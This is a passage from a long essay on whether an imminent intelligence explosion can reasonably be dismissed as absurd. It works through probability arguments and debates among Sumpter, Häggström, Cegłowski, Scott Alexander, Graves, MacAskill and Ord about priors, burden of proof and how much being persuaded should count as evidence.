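David Lewis, one of the most influential American philosophers of the last century, held a view that almost nobody else could believe, called modal realism. It says that every way the world might have been is a way that some world is. Phillip Bricker explains in *David Lewis* (2014) that these worlds are as real as ours but cut off from it in space, time and causation. Louis deRosset shows in *Lewis's Argument for Possible Worlds* (2023) how quickly this view leads to an incredible conclusion. There might have been talking donkeys, so some possible world has talking donkeys in it. Possible worlds are things of the same kind as our own surroundings, so there are talking donkeys.

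Other philosophers often answered Lewis with what he called an incredulous stare. The sociologist Kieran Healy (2002), in *David Lewis*, describes it as a look of sheer disbelief, perhaps mixed with ridicule, without any real counterargument.

deRosset finds two replies in Lewis. One is to make the view sound less strange. A host who says that there is only one bottle of beer left means in the house, and doesn't mean in the universe. In the same way, Lewis thought, people who say that there are no talking donkeys mean that there are none in our world, and he agreed with them. *Modal Realism*, an introductory account, adds that his worlds increase the number of things that exist but not the number of kinds.

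His other reply is that the alternatives are worse. One alternative is that a possible world is just a complete story, so a story about a talking donkey doesn't commit anyone to the donkey's existence. Its defenders then have to say which stories count. If they choose the stories that could be true, they rely on the idea of possibility that the theory was meant to explain. If they choose the stories that don't imply a contradiction, they have to include one about a ferret that is both invisible and reddish green, because no rule of logic forbids such a ferret.

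In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), Lewis accepted that disagreeing so sharply with common sense counted seriously against his theory, but he judged that the theory's benefits outweighed this. Bricker reports that Lewis didn't think the case for his view was, or could be, decisive. By the early 1980s, his critics had backed up their incredulous stares with arguments and rival accounts of possible worlds, which gave him something to answer.

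Disbelief in Lewis's other worlds has less support than disbelief in Zeno's conclusion that nothing moves, because nobody could look and find that the other worlds aren't there. The forecast of an imminent intelligence explosion resembles Lewis's theory in that no observation yet contradicts it, so its strangeness counts against it, but good evidence could outweigh that. Unlike Lewis's theory, the forecast will be tested, and by the early 2030s people will know whether machines outthought everybody by the end of this decade.

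### What the probabilities require

Probability theory turns the comparison of plausibility into a constraint. If some premises entail a conclusion, the conclusion is true in every situation in which all the premises are true, and perhaps in others. So it can't be less probable than the premises taken together:

P(conclusion) ≥ P(all the premises are true)

Suppose a listener gives each of the five premises of a valid argument a probability of 0.9. If the premises are independent, meaning that learning that one is true wouldn't change the probability of the others, the probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Even if they aren't independent, that probability is at least 0.5, because the chance that at least one premise is false can't exceed the sum of their individual chances of being false, which is 0.5. The conclusion must be at least as probable as all five premises together,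 so if she gives it a probability of 0.02, her probabilities are inconsistent.

She can resolve the conflict by raising her probability for the conclusion to 0.59 or more. If she wants to keep it at 0.02, she has to lower the probability that all five premises are true to 0.02. If the premises are independent and she lowers them equally, each drops to about 0.46, since 0.46⁵ is about 0.02. If she leaves four of them at 0.9, the fifth has to drop to about 0.03. She could also compromise by raising the conclusion to 0.2 and lowering each premise to about 0.72.

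The figure of 0.46 seems harsh, because it means she thinks each premise is more likely false than true. But the premises don't stay independent if her only reason for doubting them is that she disbelieves the conclusion. If four of them turned out to be true, she would suspect the fifth more. She initially put the chance that at least one premise was false at 0.41 and the chance that any particular one was false at 0.1, about 24 percent of 0.41. If she becomes 98 percent sure that at least one is false, and has no new reason to single any out, each is false with probability 0.98 × 0.24, or about 0.24. So she can consistently give every premise a probability of about 0.76 and still find the conclusion incredible.

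This more comfortable position requires her to revise her view as evidence comes in. Suppose researchers establish four of the five premises beyond doubt. By the same arithmetic, the probability that all five are true rises from 0.02 to about 0.11, and her probability for the conclusion must rise to at least that level. If she still says 0.02, she needs a separate reason to distrust the remaining premise.

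A weakness can be harder to find in a longer argument. In *Philosophical Proofs Against Common Sense*, Bryan Frances gives a chain that starts with the premise that anyone with less than 1 cent is not rich. If so, anyone with less than 2 cents is not rich, and so on up to 10¹⁴ cents, which is a trillion dollars. Every premise looks certain, yet together they imply that nobody with less than a trillion dollars is rich. Because there are about a hundred trillion premises, an average doubt of one in a hundred trillion about each is enough to reject the conclusion. Arguments for an intelligence explosion have only a handful of premises. A listener who gives the conclusion a 2 percent chance must therefore have a large doubt about at least one of them. It is fair to ask her which, even if she can only answer that it is among the five.

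The constraint sets only a minimum probability for the conclusion. Any chance that the steps don't follow lowers that minimum, and the conclusion may also be true for reasons outside the argument. Gary Drescher, whom Gwern quotes, distinguishes invalidating an argument, by finding a bad step or a false premise, from countering it with an argument for the opposite conclusion. A critic who shows that one route won't lead to an intelligence explosion has invalidated an argument, but that alone doesn't justify 2 percent, because there may be another route.

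Coherence also doesn't determine which number should change. Someone who raises the conclusion to 0.59 is as consistent as someone who lowers the premises to 0.46. A fanatic who protects a cherished belief by lowering his confidence in whatever conflicts with it is just as consistent, and Gwern warns that arguing backwards can become an excuse for doing this. Gwern's example is the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, as Thomas Nagel describes him. Plantinga thinks that someone who remembers not committing a crime can reasonably trust his memory, even against very convincing evidence that he did it. He thinks a Christian can likewise hold on to the resurrection by faith, whatever biology shows about the dead in general. The two may be equally confident, but memory, unlike faith, is a source of knowledge that both believers and atheists rely on every day. The listener's 2 percent should therefore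 be judged by where it comes from.

### Is it as certain as a hand?

The listener can point to long experience of gradual change. New machines have taken time to build and longer to spread, and most of daily life has stayed the same from one year to the next. Such experience can justify beliefs about the future. In *Dogmatism and Moorean Reasoning*, Markos Valaris imagines a woman named Mary who infers from past Januaries in Moscow that next January will be cold there. Most people would say that she is justified, and even that she knows it, and a clever argument for a warm January would not easily change her mind. Over a short enough period, the listener's belief is at least as strong as Mary's. People can be about as certain that no intelligence explosion will make machines outthink everybody by tomorrow morning as they can be of anything about the future.

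The listener can't observe 2030 the way Moore could observe his hands, so she has to rely on past experience to forecast that change will still be gradual then. That experience supports her forecast only to the extent that whatever kept change gradual will still be at work. Mary has no reason to think that Russia's climate will be transformed by next January, but the advocate of an intelligence explosion gives the listener a reason to think her own case is different. People did the research in all the years she remembers, and AI systems may soon do it instead.

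Barry Stroud, a critic of Moore whom Lycan discusses, tells a story that fits this exchange. A duke has died, and an apprentice detective gets a list of everyone who was in the house. He eliminates all of them but the butler and announces that he knows the butler did it. His master points out that the list may be incomplete. It would be absurd for the apprentice to reply that the list must be complete because he knows the butler did it. Stroud thinks Moore makes the same mistake, which is doubtful, since Moore's hands were in plain view. But the listener does make it if she is given a reason to think the past is a poor guide and replies that she knows nothing so strange will happen. She can still argue that the reason is bad, perhaps because automated research would also run into slow experiments or scarce chips, but then she has started to examine the argument.

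Kelly's way of counting doesn't help the listener much either. Accepting the sceptic's principle would mean giving up millions of judgements about what people know, whereas accepting that an explosion will come by 2030 would leave all her beliefs about the past unchanged. She would have to revise many expectations about her own life, and the philosopher Gilbert Harman has argued that people should resolve conflicts among their beliefs with as little change as possible. But she holds those expectations partly because she assumes that no explosion is coming, and Rinard argues that beliefs that depend on an assumption are irrelevant to whether one should keep it. So her expectations are not further evidence for the assumption, however many she has.

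She also has a weaker case than Moore, who was surer that his pencil existed than of any premise Russell could offer. If she gives an explosion by 2030 a 2 percent chance, she is 98 percent sure that it won't happen. She may well be more than 98 percent sure of some of the advocate's premises, such as that AI systems already write much of the software used to build new ones. By Moore's test, she should keep those premises and look for one she trusts less.

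## Two cases for dismissing the claim without a detailed examination

The listener could spend weeks looking for the premise she trusts least, and she may not know enough about AI to do it well. Two writers have argued that she needn't bother. One thinks there is nothing worth examining because nobody has data that bear on the question. The other thinks she would learn little from examining the argument because clever people can argue a person into almost anything.

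### Flying chariots

In *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense*, Sumpter (2013) discussed a short book by Luke Muehlhauser and some articles by Nick Bostrom. He found no logical mistake in them, but objected that their conclusions had no connection with anything anyone had observed. He explained this with a story set in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago.

In Sumpter's example, you have just seen your first wheeled chariot and start to imagine what might follow. Some magical power could replace the horses. People could travel on tracks across the whole planet at twenty times running speed. Chariots might even fly one day, and drop a bomb that destroys a city. Your neighbours tell you that this is nonsense and that you should get on with the harvest. So you build a four-wheeled wagon to carry the crops, and Sumpter writes that you have advanced science by doing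 so.

Everything you imagined came true, but Sumpter thinks your neighbours were right all the same. He puts the point in Bayesian terms. Let M1 be the forecast of flying bomb machines and M2 the forecast of a four-wheeled wagon. The data are one passing chariot. Someone who has seen two wheels work can reasonably expect four to work, but a chariot is hardly any evidence about flight or explosives. If P(M1 | data) stands for the probability of M1 given the data, then

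P(M2 | data) ≫ P(M1 | data)

and Sumpter calls M1 nonsense because the gap is so large. In this sense, a forecast can be nonsense on the evidence of its day and still come true.

He is right about that. Suppose a thousand villagers each make a wild prediction because of something they saw that morning, and one of the predictions comes true. A neighbour who disbelieved all thousand was still using her evidence well. So an advocate of an intelligence explosion gains little by naming visionaries who were laughed at and turned out to be right, unless he can show that they had good evidence at the time.

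The comparison between M1 and M2 is a weaker part of the case. Statisticians usually compare rival models, so that evidence for one makes the other less probable. Wagons and bombers aren't rivals, and people went on to build both. To find out how probable M1 is, you have to compare it with its denial, and the wagon doesn't help with that. Sumpter also lists forecasts he finds more probable than an intelligence explosion, such as a person-sized robot that can walk for two minutes in a gust of wind without falling over. They were surely more probable, but the probability of an explosion could still be one in ten or one in a million.

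The story favours the sceptic on timing more than Sumpter says. If a Mesopotamian had predicted flying chariots within a few years, and his descendants had kept repeating the prediction, they would have been wrong for almost 5,000 years.

### Häggström's half marathon

Häggström answered the next day. He thought Sumpter was claiming both that an intelligence explosion isn't a scientific topic and that it's very unlikely.

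Sumpter thought science required people to repeatedly make models, check the predictions against data and revise the models. Nobody in 2013 could check a forecast of an intelligence explosion around 2100. Häggström replied that nobody can check a forecast of the distant climate either, but climate scientists deduce such forecasts from parts they can test now, such as the greenhouse effect and the carbon cycle. Nor has anyone tested whether a newborn baby would survive half an hour in a tank of fuming nitric acid, but chemistry and physiology leave no doubt that it would die. He thought the theory of an intelligence explosion also had some tested parts. Computer hardware had been improving exponentially, nature had produced intelligent life at least once, and psychologists had documented many biases in human thinking.

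This refutes the idea that a forecast is unscientific because nobody can test it yet, but it doesn't show that the tested parts support this particular forecast. Climate scientists use well-understood physics to connect the tested parts of their forecasts, and nothing comparable led from Häggström's three facts to an intelligence explosion. He said himself that climate science was on incomparably firmer ground. A commenter objected that world population and human lifespan had also grown fast and would have to stop growing. Häggström agreed that all exponential growth flattens out, but said it was an open problem whether this would happen before or after machines became far more capable than people.

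He thought Sumpter had confused difficulty with improbability in claiming that an explosion is very unlikely. One task can be far harder than another and still be almost as likely to succeed. As an example, he noted that he had finished the Gothenburg half marathon all 16 times he had entered. Running the full 21,097.5 metres is many times harder than running the first 500, but he put his chance of finishing the next race at 0.97 and of completing the first 500 metres at 0.995.

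The race consists of about 42 stretches of 500 metres. If each carried an independent 0.5 percent risk of failure, his chance of finishing would be 0.995⁴², or about 0.81. His figure of 0.97 implies that once he has completed the first stretch, the risk on each later one is about 0.06 percent. A long project's chance of success depends on how risky the later steps are once the earlier ones have succeeded. In an intelligence explosion, the later steps might get easier, because better machines would be doing the work, or harder, because the easy improvements would be gone. Many of the critics' objections about growth concern which of these would happen.

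One of Häggström's readers thought the example was weak, since a half marathon is the same 500 metres over and over, and suggested rockets instead. In 1919 someone could have argued that Robert Goddard, the best rocket builder alive, could hardly make a rocket fly straight for ten metres, so a trip to the moon was extremely improbable. Engineers achieved it fifty years later, one step at a time. The reader concluded only that nobody in 1919 could have known whether a moon landing was likely.

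### Ungrounded or improbable

In the comments under Häggström's post, Sumpter explained why he called an explosion ungrounded rather than improbable. He accepted the figures for the half marathon because he had a good model of running, tested on Häggström and on many people like him. He could also estimate how long next year's robots would stay upright from the designs and performance of earlier ones, though not whether a robot would ever be fully autonomous. But he didn't know where to begin modelling an intelligence explosion. He could start from bioengineering, from hardware trends, or from the programs that play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but any such model would contain many quantities he couldn't estimate. Some of these models would predict an explosion and others wouldn't.

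Häggström's misreading is understandable, since M1 in the chariot story is nonsense because its probability is so low. The clarified position is easier to defend, but it gives much less support to someone who finds the claim absurd. If several models fit the data and some of them predict an explosion, the data don't justify a low probability. Someone who gives those models a fifth of her confidence should put the chance of an explosion at about a fifth. She could give them a thousandth instead, but "nobody knows" doesn't justify that weighting, so she would need a reason for it.

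Häggström also warned against treating a probability as small because it is hard to estimate. He quoted the writer Nassim Taleb on a Stone Age forecaster who has to predict the wheel. If the forecaster can describe a wheel, he already knows how to build one. Inventions are therefore very hard to forecast, but that doesn't make them less likely to arrive.

Sumpter therefore gives a listener a reason to keep whatever probability she had before she heard the argument, but this doesn't settle whether that probability should be low.

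The two men also disagreed about who had to supply the evidence. Sumpter told Häggström that "the onus is on you to provide the data". Häggström asked which kind of data he meant. Häggström thought there was data that could inform a theory of an intelligence explosion, but agreed there was none that would prove one likely. Sumpter wanted only the first kind, but he thought the existing texts had far too little of it for the amount of theory they contained. He suggested comparing how much of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* discusses data with how much of a typical paper on the intelligence explosion does. Darwin had spent five years sailing round the world, and had questioned farmers about breeding, before he sketched his tree of life.

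Häggström concluded that they differed over how much deduction a science may base on a given amount of data. He was willing to allow more because the future of humanity might be at stake. Those stakes are a good reason to study a question with thin evidence and to fund the research, but they can't make either answer more probable.

Part of Sumpter's complaint is out of date. He claimed, as an empirical observation, that computer science was in crisis over its lack of progress, and recommended that anyone who doubted this visit a machine learning conference. AI systems now help carry out AI research, and people who want to model the result have a starting point. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyses the feedback loop mathematically and finds that much depends on a neglected quantity, the time each loop takes. In *An AI skeptic's case for recursive self-improvement*, the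 self-described sceptic gives reasons for doubt but refuses to dismiss the idea out of hand, and thinks the process might already have started. Sumpter's worry about quantities that nobody can estimate holds up better, since a small change in such a quantity can turn an explosion into ordinary growth.

### Who has to prove what

Häggström (2017) returned to the burden of proof and coined the name vulgopopperianism for a bad habit he had also noticed in other disputes. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. "All swans are white" meets this requirement because a single black swan would refute it, whereas "At least one swan is not white" does not, because no number of white swans rules out an exception elsewhere. A vulgopopperian knows a little of Popper's work and likes this asymmetry so much that he applies it to any two competing hypotheses.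 He puts the whole burden of proof on the one he dislikes, and assumes the other is true until someone conclusively proves the first.

Häggström applied this to a pair of hypotheses about superintelligence:

- **H1:** Superintelligence is hard, and human technology will not achieve it by 2100, except perhaps by extreme luck.
- **H2:** Superintelligence is relatively easy, and human technology can achieve it by 2100 if progress continues unhampered.

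A vulgopopperian who dislikes H2 can treat superintelligent machines as black swans. Building one would refute H1, and until somebody does, he takes H1 to be correct. Häggström answered by inventing a second vulgopopperian, who dislikes H1 and says that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be an obstacle, such as a mathematical proof that a design can only be found by blind search through an astronomical number of candidates. Until somebody exhibits the obstacle, he takes H2 to be correct. Häggström defends neither of them and argues that both chose their starting position arbitrarily.

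Häggström was responding to two colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, who had criticised his book and Bostrom's at a seminar in May 2016. All three accepted that superintelligence was possible in principle, because they thought that intelligence comes from physical processes and that evolution had not reached the best possible design with the human brain. But according to Häggström, his colleagues dismissed all the evidence for H2 as showing "mere logical possibility". For example, they mentioned a possible complication with the proposal to scan a human brain and copy its structure onto faster hardware, and thought that was enough to discard the whole idea.

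The quarrel continued on Facebook, where somebody asked Dubhashi whether even a small probability of H2 might deserve attention, given the stakes. He replied sarcastically that he also ignored the chance that a black hole would appear at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, and destroy the world. Häggström pointed out that physicists had published strong arguments that the probability of such a disaster was small, and that nobody had done this for AI. Dubhashi asked whether he had to compute the probability of every scenario, "however crazy", before he could call other things more pressing. He then granted that superintelligence was logically possible and asked Häggström for evidence. Häggström complained that Dubhashi demanded evidence for H2 but felt no need to supply any for H1.

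Dubhashi fairly asks whether we must investigate every crazy scenario, and we don't have to, because nobody has time. But having more pressing things to do is only a reason to spend one's time elsewhere, and it doesn't make H1 or H2 any more or less likely. The CERN example also counts against him, because people can safely ignore those black holes now only because physicists checked.

Häggström's charge is less fair to his colleagues' published case. Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) use the phrase "mere logical possibility", but they also give reasons. The exponential growth that enthusiasts cite was growth in hardware, which physical limits will eventually stop. Recent successes had come in narrow tasks such as image recognition, mostly with large amounts of labelled data, and none of the programs improved themselves in a loop. Scientists had mapped all the connections in a roundworm's nervous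 system by 2006 and still understood very little about how it works, which is a sensible reason to doubt that scanning a human brain would be enough.

These are arguments about AI that a reader can assess, but they describe the machines of 2016, so they support "not soon" much better than "not this century". Dubhashi and Lappin also say that a meaningful estimate of the probability is difficult to compute, yet in the same sentence they judge it to be "exceedingly small", at least for the foreseeable future. If the field is too immature for a credible estimate, as they say, then their own estimate isn't credible either.

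Sharing the burden of proof doesn't mean giving each side even odds. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2100 because neither side has proved its case. For the same reason, she gives it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030. Together, these estimates imply that it has no chance of arriving between 2030 and 2100. Häggström doesn't make this mistake, and said he had no strong opinion about which hypothesis was true. For a date as close as 2030, a sceptic may well be entitled to start far below even odds, provided she can explain where her figure comes from.

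The disagreement continued after the seminar. In 2025 Lappin published a book that, according to Queen Mary University of London's *New Book* (2025), still separates imagined dangers of AI from real ones. Häggström, in *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* (2025), called the handling of AI the largest and most urgent question facing humanity.

A commenter on Häggström's 2017 post dismissed the fear of superintelligence more openly than Lappin or Dubhashi had. Writing from "my computer science perspective", the commenter found the fear obviously unfounded and much like the belief that Jesus is our saviour, which many intelligent people also hold. The commenter couldn't be bothered to catch up with the debate and admitted that this weakened their credibility. Someone who reasons this way needs to explain why intelligent people's arguments should count for so little, and Maciej Cegłowski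 had offered an explanation a few months earlier.

### The visitors in robes

Cegłowski, a web developer, gave a talk in Zagreb in October 2016 and published it on Idle Words. It opens with an example of people checking a possibility that sounded crazy. Before the first atomic bomb test, somebody asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire by fusing nitrogen atoms. Physicists at Los Alamos did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski thinks they could trust their result because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly well understood, and he doesn't think anyone understands minds nearly as well.

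Cegłowski also criticises the case for superintelligence on its merits, calling it "somewhat silly, and full of unwarranted assumptions". He argues that nobody can define intelligence well enough to know whether it can keep increasing, and that being much cleverer than a cat wouldn't have enabled Stephen Hawking to talk it into a carrier. The best AI systems of 2016 had improved because people fed them more data, and he doubts that a machine could repeat that process on itself.

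Cegłowski has a separate argument for listeners who can't judge these points. He tells a story about visitors in funny robes. After an hour with them, you believe in their UFO more strongly than you have ever believed anything. But they also live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and they have a brilliant argument for ignoring what that suggests. Cegłowski would ignore that argument, because it comes from the same people and you can't check it any better than their case for the UFO.

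He has a personal reason for this advice. In his twenties he used to drive home at night through the forests of Vermont, listening to a radio programme whose host interviewed conspiracy theorists. Sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, sure that a UFO was about to abduct him. He learned that he was "an incredibly persuadable person", and he says that reading about superintelligence gives him the same feeling.

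Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (June 2026) recommended Cegłowski's 2016 talk and repeated his remark that AI risk is like string theory, fun to think about but "completely inaccessible to experiment". It left out the qualification that follows in his sentence, "given our current technology". That qualification matters because the remark was reasonable about self-improving machines in 2016, but people can now measure how much AI systems contribute to AI research.

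### Learning not to listen

Cegłowski credits Scott Alexander with explaining what had happened to him on those drives. In Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander recalls a friend who complained that most people lack the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought people should accept whatever is proved to them, even if it is unwelcome. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he decided that doing so would be a terrible idea.

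As a young man, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around catastrophes in the sky. Velikovsky seemed obviously right. Then Alexander read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't understand how he had ever believed him, but the replies to the rebuttals convinced him again. He stopped changing his mind after he read other cranks. One explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, another as a memory of a change in the earth's orbit, and others blamed a lost Ice Age civilisation or giant waves from a meteor. These theories all seemed practically proven, but they couldn't all be right. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should believe the professors of archaeology.

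He calls this attitude epistemic learned helplessness. If someone brings him a good argument that the Early Bronze Age was completely different from what historians believe, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind. He reasons that false arguments in this field convince him as easily as true ones, so being convinced is no evidence and he should keep his prior. This is right, but he overstates it when he says that he won't admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person has a point, because even a prior of 1 percent leaves some possibility that the claim is true.

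Slate Star Codex limits the rule in ways that are easy to miss in Cegłowski's version. Alexander applies it to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. He also sees what would be lost if everybody followed it. People who never learn to ignore arguments are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. What people call weird also depends on where they grew up, and in some circles that includes the claim that astrology doesn't work.

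The rule also works only if there is somebody to defer to. For the Bronze Age, Alexander can rely on professors who broadly agree with one another. A listener who wants to do the same for an intelligence explosion finds that some computer scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, take it seriously and others don't. When the commenter with the computer science perspective claimed to speak for the whole profession, Häggström replied that surveys of researchers didn't support this. Deferring to experts therefore leaves the listener uncertain and gives her no grounds to call the idea absurd.

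### Does a good argument make the robes irrelevant?

Matthew Graves replied to Cegłowski in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the dangers of advanced AI, so it was among Cegłowski's targets. Graves grants that looking cranky is evidence against an idea, and that most people who expected the world to be transformed soon have been wrong. But he thinks such evidence loses its force once you have heard the arguments, because they are better evidence than appearances. For example, a person who expects human-level AI may have good reasons, even if they look as much like a crank as someone who expects UFOs in Greenland this century and has none.

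Statisticians say in such cases that the argument screens off the appearance. If a scruffy stranger tells you that one of your tyres is flat, whether he seems honest matters only until you look at the tyre. But if he tells you that your gearbox is about to fail and you can't follow his explanation, it is still sensible to consider whether he would profit from the repair. Graves's reply is right for people who can judge arguments about AI. Cegłowski says that he can't, at least when the conclusion is frightening and the speaker is clever, so someone in his position still has reason to take the speaker's robes into account.

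Graves also doubts that looking at the robes works as well as people think. A clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 is as easy to mock as one who says that 2 + 2 = 5. A useful argument, such as showing that 2 + 2 = 5 implies 0 = 1, works better against false claims than against true ones. If the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, people could have doubted him because almost nobody in history had done anything similar, and they would have been wrong. Anyone who bet against the Wright brothers because so many others had failed to fly would have lost money.

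He would have lost that one bet, but he would have done very well betting against every inventor of a flying machine in the previous century. Graves accepts this reasoning when experiments are cheap, since the successful inventor will soon prove everyone wrong. He thinks it is fatally flawed when people can't safely wait for the experiment. That may be a reason to prepare, as a family insures its house without expecting a fire.

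Graves's test works better against the signs of a cult that Cegłowski finds among people who worry about AI. They talk about enormous stakes, feel that they must act at once, and ask for money. But people who had correctly foreseen a machine far cleverer than any human would do all of this too. Signs that follow from the content of a claim are weak evidence about whether it is true. Living in a remote compound and speaking in unison are stronger evidence, because people expecting a UFO would not need to do either.

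### How much it means to be convinced

Cegłowski and Graves disagree about how often false claims convince a listener, which differs from person to person. Suppose that of 10,000 claims that sound as strange as an imminent intelligence explosion, 100 are true and 9,900 are false, and a listener hears the best argument for each. If 80 percent of the true claims and 40 percent of the false ones convince her, she believes 80 truths and 3,960 falsehoods, so a claim that has convinced her has about a 2 percent chance of being true. If only 1 percent of the false claims convince her, she believes 80 truths and 99 falsehoods, and the chance rises to about 45 percent.

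| Share of false claims that convince her | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a claim is true once it has convinced her |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 1 | 1 percent |
| 40 percent | 2 | 2 percent |
| 10 percent | 8 | 7 percent |
| 1 percent | 80 | 45 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 800 | 89 percent |

Alexander puts himself in the top row for ancient history. Cegłowski was also near the top on his night drives. Graves writes for people in much lower rows.

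The listener can use the same figures to decide whether the examination is worth her time. If 40 percent of false claims convince her, weeks of study will move her probability from 1 percent to about 2 percent if she is convinced and 0.3 percent if she isn't, so she could reasonably spend those weeks on something else. If only 1 percent of false claims convince her, her probability will end up at about 45 percent or 0.2 percent, and it would be odd not to examine the claim.

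She can't find her own rate from how careful she feels, since Alexander felt sure each time he changed his mind. A better way is to use his test with the cranks. She can read the best case that an explosion will come within a few years, then the best case that it won't. If each convinces her completely as she reads it, she is in one of the upper rows. She should include Cegłowski's talk in the test, because it is funny and very persuasive, and someone who can be persuaded to believe in a UFO can also be persuaded to dismiss a real danger.

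Another way is for her to have a friend who knows the subject plant mistakes in some sound arguments, and see how many she catches. Psychologists have done a simple version of this. In the syllogism experiments by Evans and colleagues, students accepted unbelievable conclusions 5 to 9 times as often when the argument was valid as when it wasn't. A likelihood ratio in that range would raise a prior of 1 percent to about 5 to 8 percent. But the students could take the premises for granted, and someone who also has to judge the premises, in a technical field, will probably do worse.

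She can also follow Alexander's advice to keep score, by counting how many of the strange ideas that once convinced her have since turned out to be false. She needs a written record from the time, because people tend to forget that they were ever convinced. She should count only ideas from fields she knows roughly as well as she knows AI. An engineer who is easily convinced by theories about Atlantis may still be hard to fool about engines, and Cegłowski's trouble with UFOs is little evidence of how he judges software.

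How often false claims convince her depends on her method as well as her talent. The ones that reach her will convince her more often than false claims in general, because people repeat only the unusually persuasive ones. She can lower her rate by requiring a claim to survive its critics' best replies before she accepts it. Suppose this cuts the share of false claims that convince her from 40 percent to 5, but also cuts the share of true claims she accepts from 80 percent to 60. The likelihood ratio rises from 2 to 12, so being convinced now raises a prior of 1 percent to about 11 percent. This only works for people who can tell a good reply from a bad one, so it didn't help Alexander, who found every reply convincing.

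Until she has tested herself, she has to allow for not knowing how easily false claims convince her. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that 40 percent or 1 percent of them do. Once a strange argument has convinced her, the chance that its claim is true is just under 4 percent. Averaging the chances for the two cases, 2 percent and 45 percent, would give more than 20 percent. That is too high because she would be convinced far more often in the 40 percent case, so being convinced is strong evidence that she is in it.

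## How improbable an explosion is before any argument

The listener's calculations began from an invented prior of 1 percent. If she had started from one in a billion, even someone false claims almost never convince would have finished below one in a million. So a careful sceptic can make a better objection than "that sounds absurd", namely that the claim was so improbable to begin with that no argument of this kind could make it credible.

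Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, thinks that people who call a claim "too wild" usually mean roughly that it is unlikely before you hear any argument for it. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), he gives the example of a founder who says her startup will be the next Google. You may see no flaw in her plan, but there are perhaps millions of startups and almost none become Google, however sure their founders are. Her claim therefore has a low prior probability, and she has to show what makes her company different. It is much less obvious what to count when estimating the prior for an intelligence explosion.

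### The most influential people who will ever live

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that such claims are very unlikely to be true. He measures how influential a time is by how much good a person could expect to do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it for later. He then asks how likely we are to be among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

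He thinks that before looking at any evidence, you should reason as if you were a random member of the whole population. For example, the chance that a random person in Scotland is among its 100 funniest people is 100 in 5.4 million. If humans settle even 0.1 percent of the stars in the Milky Way, there could be a trillion trillion people to come, and your chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. That is about the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, your chance is still one in 100 million.

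To raise the probability from one in 100 million to one in ten, you would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. MacAskill compares this with the ratio of about 3 from a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance. He doubts that informal arguments about the future can provide much stronger evidence than such a trial.

But ordinary evidence can be very strong. Like Alexander's random number, the order of a shuffled pack of cards is improbable beforehand, at about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet you are right to believe what you see. MacAskill accepts this, but distinguishes claims that are merely unlikely from claims that are also "fishy". Suppose the cards come out in perfect order, from two to ace in each suit. Even if you thought there was only one chance in a thousand that somebody had forgotten to shuffle a sorted pack, that is now a far better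 explanation than luck. Similarly, when someone concludes that she lives at the most important moment in history, a mistake in her reasoning is likelier than the coincidence.

He gives two reasons to expect such mistakes: people see the importance of present events more easily than that of distant ones, and people who want action on a danger are tempted to overstate it. In the third century BC, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer his rivals at once, saying, "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages". The king conquered them, and his dynasty fell about fifteen years later.

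MacAskill's earlier version, the 2019 post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, puts a rough number on this. He assumes that people had strong-seeming evidence that theirs was the most important time in only one of the past hundred centuries. He considers this generous to his opponents, given the founding of the great religions, the Reformation and the world wars. Seeming to live at such a time then has a likelihood ratio of at most 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to at most 1 in 1,000. His own final estimate was between 0.1 and 1 percent, which he said felt made-up and unstable.

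### Influence is not the same as an explosion

An intelligence explosion could come soon without making us the most influential people ever. It might come in 2029 but be impossible to steer, or go well whatever people did. Later generations might also have better opportunities to influence the future, for example when they begin to settle other galaxies. And we could be the most influential people because of engineered viruses, even if there were no explosion.

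MacAskill attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky the view that the first superintelligence will determine the whole future of civilisation, according to its own goals or those of whoever controls it. The people who shape it would then be the most influential who ever live. He argues that anyone who can't believe we are that influential has to reject this view of superintelligence.

How far this argument reaches depends on how closely someone ties the two claims together. Let H be the claim that we are among the most influential people ever, and let *q* be the probability of H if an explosion comes soon. Then

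P(explosion soon) ≤ P(H) / *q*

If P(H) is 1 in 1,000 and *q* is one half, the probability of an explosion soon is at most 0.2 percent. If *q* is one in a hundred, the limit is 10 percent. The argument is therefore strongest against people who say that the next billion years depend on this decade, and it has little force against the weaker claim of Chan and colleagues. Someone with independent evidence of an explosion could also keep her estimate of its probability and raise P(H) instead.

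### Ord's shrinking prior

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to human survival, replied under MacAskill's 2019 post that the conclusion depended mostly on the choice of prior, and that MacAskill had chosen the wrong one. Some events, such as human extinction or someone permanently fixing the world's values, can happen only once. If such an event happens in one century, it can't happen in a later one, so early centuries are more likely than late ones to contain the decisive event.

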